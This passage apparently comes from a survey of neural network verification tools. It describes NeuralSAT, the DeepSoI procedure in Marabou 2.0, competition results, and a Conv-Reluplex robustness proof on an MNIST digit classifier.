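The SMT approach continues in two later tools. One of them, NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, learns conflict clauses as a SAT solver does but relies on abstraction to rule out cases.

The other is Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that a procedure called DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex's repairs as the default. DeepSoI adds up how far the current values violate all the ReLU conditions and searches, partly at random, for values that reduce this total. If a split is needed, it chooses the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total. Marabou also runs DeepPoly or CROWN each time the search reaches a new case and passes the tighter bounds to the solver. Marabou came second in the 2023 competition, ahead of all other tools that ran without a graphics processor, but it does not appear in the results for 2025 or 2026.

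Xu, Li and colleagues extended Reluplex to image networks in *Conv-Reluplex*. They ran it on the final, fully connected layers of a small MNIST network, after the earlier layers had reduced the image to a set of features. If Reluplex finds features that change the network's answer, their program works backwards through the earlier layers to construct an image that produces them. For one image of a 6, Reluplex proved that the answer stays the same when each feature changes by up to 0.2, and at 0.3 it found features that the network classifies as a 5. These limits apply to the features, so the proof does not show how far the pixels can safely change.
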